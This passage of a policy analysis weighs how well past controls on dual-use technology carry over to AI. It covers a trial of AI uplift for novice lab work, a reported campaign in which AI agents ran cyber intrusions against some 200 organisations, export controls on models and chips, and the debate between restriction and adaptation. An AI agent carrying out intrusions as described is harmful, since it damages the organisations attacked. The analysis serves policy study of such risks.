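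A randomised laboratory trial in 2026 tested the effect of AI help more directly, with 153 novices. About four of the 77 people who had help from AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory work, compared with about five of the 76 who did not (6.6%). The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but so few succeeded that, by a rough calculation, the result is also compatible with AI help making success about twice as likely. The participants used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have far surpassed.

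Tests of the models themselves gave more worrying results. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that between June and August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. The trial used models from about the same period. Together, the findings suggest that a model can know more than an expert without making a novice much better at laboratory work. We don't know whether this remains true of newer models, and a trained biologist might benefit much more than a novice.

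Hacking is different because a model can do the practical part itself. It types commands, and the target computer's immediate response shows whether a step worked.

In October 2026, CrowdStrike reported on Vapor Panda, its name for a spying group linked to China. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group began using ARTEX on 17 October. Over 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence companies. ARTEX is software that gives language models tools and divides the work among several agents, which are models that act on their own for many steps. Vapor Panda ran it mostly on a DeepSeek model. A human operator set the goals and stepped in at important decisions, while the agents chose and sent the commands.

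The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations. *CrowdStrike* (2026), from the little-known outlet The Vanguard USA, reports that the company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, but this number includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

A person hacking by hand typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could send more than 1,500, according to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, quoted in The Vanguard USA. In a single intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens. CrowdStrike concluded that tools like this will let small teams "quickly scale intrusions across many targets", as quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026).

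The campaign is weaker evidence that AI turns novices into hackers. Vapor Panda had been spying since 2021, and the agents used familiar techniques. They relied on authentication keys in a 2022 directory export that the operator gave them to break into one Greek government body. AI mainly saved experienced attackers work. Other cases point towards less experienced users. CrowdStrike linked ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions to someone probably acting alone. iTnews reports that Google researcher Rohit Nambiar described the recent activity as a warning shot from unsophisticated amateurs and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human direction.

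It is unclear from the press coverage whether Vapor Panda downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used a hosted service, so the campaign doesn't show that open weights were decisive.

Misuse will probably stay much rarer than access for both kinds of harm, if only because most people don't want to attack anyone. But a shortage of skill explains this better in biology than in hacking. The number of attackers is also a less reliable guide to the damage than it used to be, because one group can now attack 200 organisations in less than two weeks.

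### Export controls work better on equipment than on published information

In the 1990s the American government investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software, and protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Export controls apply when something crosses a border. Equipment has to cross again for every new buyer, while information can be copied abroad after it gets out once.

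The problem with controlling encryption was more practical than legal. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that the debates following the encryption lawsuits established that governments can control intangible code. But Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that such controls have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, applies this history to AI. He argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can still reduce the risk only if they act at the right chokepoints.

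ARTEX is a recent example of this loss of control. iTnews reports that its developer withdrew the code in October 2026 because of misuse, but copies still circulate and someone sells a commercial edition.

The largest models take hours to copy, while encryption code fits on a T-shirt, but this is a weak objection because a few hours is not much protection. A stronger one is that the encryption controls did some good from the government's point of view, because they probably slowed the spread of strong encryption. An imperfect control can still delay the spread of a technology if it begins before publication.

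#### Controls on hosted models

The order that took Fable 5 offline was an export control. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, available to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5.

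People did lose access, but whether the control prevented any harm is disputed. Hoefer notes that Anthropic described the behaviour that prompted the order as widely available from other models, and that at least one security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. The order also cut off American customers, whom it was not meant to affect.

Customers who lose access can also turn to other suppliers. National Law Review reports that by mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Many of these models can be downloaded, so an American order can't switch them off. Frequent orders of this kind could push customers towards models that no government can suspend.

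#### China's draft controls

The Chinese government is considering controls of its own. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. Companies must already register exports of these technologies while the ministries decide. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), exempts anything that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

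According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the proposal would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The ban on malware generators covers only those that meet certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The weights of frontier models are among the technologies that would need a licence.

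ChinaTalk reports that a model would need a licence if it passed any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking on some measure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead describes a rule covering models that are trained on "important data" and also meet the size or ranking threshold. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models released since mid-2024, including K3, that have at least two trillion parameters.

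The exemption for published technology in China's draft rule reflects the lesson from encryption. An American rule that briefly controlled model weights in 2025, before it was withdrawn, also excluded published ones, as Gomes notes. The Chinese exemption creates a loophole, because a company could publish a large model before the rule takes effect. The draft also leaves some doubt about how officials would treat publication, although the form for registering exports asks about those made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

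Foreigners could still use a restricted model through a Chinese company's app or website, The Straits Times reports. China would thus control only the weights, whereas the American order in June cut off the online service. If the aim is to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, China's choice makes more sense. But the rule wouldn't prevent Vapor Panda or anyone else from misusing a hosted model, or stop a foreign developer from publishing an equally capable one. On 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the plan as a proposal.

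#### Controls on chips

Chips resemble uranium more than encryption code, since buyers can't copy them and few companies can make the best ones. The evidence that controlling them works is mixed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls have limited the computing power available to Chinese companies. But DeepSeek still released highly competitive models, and developers can make up for some of the missing chips with more efficient algorithms. Just Security similarly judges that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays but can't determine which country leads in AI.

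Both parts of the lesson therefore hold, though the nuclear precedent overstates how much to expect from the second. Controlling equipment delays a rival's next model but does nothing about the models people have already downloaded.

### Society adapts after a technology spreads

The last lesson is that when control fails, people change their habits and institutions pass laws and build defences, until the technology does less harm than it did at first. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of British pedestrians, who are much less likely to die in road collisions than they once were. Greater caution explains only part of this decline, and speed limits and safety campaigns also helped, so adaptation took deliberate work.

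Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation to AI into three kinds, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent emails to a company's staff:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for example by keeping staff contact details private.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files.
- Remedy reduces the damage afterwards. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't trust what they have stolen.

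None of these measures depends on which model the criminal used or how they got it, which is the main advantage of adaptation over control. But adaptation works only if defences exist, the people at risk can adopt them soon enough, and society survives the early failures well enough to learn from them.

#### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan find their best precedent in computer security. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these tools too, but governments did not have to restrict them. The tools came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

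Kapoor and Narayanan also object to the side effects of restriction. They are most wary of measures that act on feared harms, burden companies that did not cause them, and bypass normal lawmaking. The June order to Anthropic has all these features, since it followed a report of what attackers might do, burdened a developer and its customers, and took the form of an unpublished letter. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to grow. As capable models become easier to build, a government determined to stop their spread would have to control open weights, then hosted access, and perhaps even research.

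Still, they concede that attackers briefly had the advantage in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They accept that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run, and they describe testing before release as a relatively mild measure that could give defenders time. They also admit that the American government has done little of what resilience requires.

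Toner shares their doubts about permanent restriction but is less optimistic that an adaptation buffer will be long enough. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Society has experience with people misusing powerful tools, but not with machines that escape human control.

#### The case for restriction

The most direct opponents of this view are Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. In Toner's description, they propose tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models and building stronger safeguards to keep such models away from malicious users indefinitely. They argue that enough people would attempt a massive attack, that society can't reliably stop them, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. Toner accepts these premises but not the conclusion that only restriction can help.

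The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan were answering, stresses that AI developers don't know which dangerous abilities will emerge. He thinks this uncertainty can justify stopping companies from selling certain products. He concedes that AI's effect on jobs has so far been slow and ordinary.

Other advocates of restriction want less than their language suggests. When Toner presses them, many say they would settle for delaying open releases by a year or two, preventing the theft of frontier models and giving defenders time to adapt. She supports something similar.

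Some supporters of open models also accept limits. AI Frontiers would allow restrictions where a risk is unacceptable and no cheaper measure can reduce it, and is open to requiring outside tests before release. It argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages. The ARTEX campaigns have made that claim hard to defend where hacking is concerned. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks just as other developers do.

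#### What remains in dispute

Few of these writers reject either delay or preparation outright, but they disagree more about how long a delay is possible and what enforcing it would require. Open models now trail closed ones by several months, so those who want a delay of one or two years want a much longer gap than exists today. They would have to persuade or compel every developer near the frontier to cooperate, including those in other countries. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that this would take increasingly intrusive rules.

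But the precedents for adaptation come from harms that were frequent and limited. People learned from road accidents and computer worms, and society could absorb the losses in the meantime. The first engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone had learned anything. Building resilience beforehand can still help, but governments would have to do it without the experience that made earlier adaptation succeed. The precedents are therefore a much better guide to fraud and ordinary hacking than to rare catastrophes. Delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities by even a few months is more useful against rare catastrophes, provided somebody uses the time to prepare.

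### Verdicts on the six lessons

The confidence column refers to the verdict, not to the original lesson.

| Lesson | Property it needs | Holds for hosted models? | Holds for open weights? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost keeps most people out | Cost stays high for latecomers, and nobody can copy the result | For building a frontier model, but not for using one | No, apart from the cost of running the largest models | High |
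| Built-in limits restrain users | Users can't easily remove the limit or find a product without it | Mostly, but less so against determined users | Not for refusals; sometimes for knowledge left out of training | High for refusals, medium for missing knowledge |
| Suppliers can screen physical inputs | Attackers need a material from a few suppliers who can recognise a dangerous order | Yes for biological and chemical harm; no for digital harm | The same | Medium |
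| Practical skill keeps misuse rare | The hardest part is hands-on skill that a model can't supply | So far for biological harm; less and less for hacking | The same | Medium for biology, because the trial was small and its models are old; medium for hacking |
| Export controls fail on published information but can hold on equipment | The item must cross a border again for each new user | A government can cut off access, but many legitimate users lose it too; chip controls delay new models | No control after publication; licensing and chip controls can cause delay beforehand | High for published weights, medium for chips |
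| Society adapts after a technology spreads | Early harms are survivable, and defences arrive in time | Yes for frequent, limited harms; the provider can give defenders more time | Yes for the same harms, but with less time to prepare | Medium for frequent harms, low for catastrophes |
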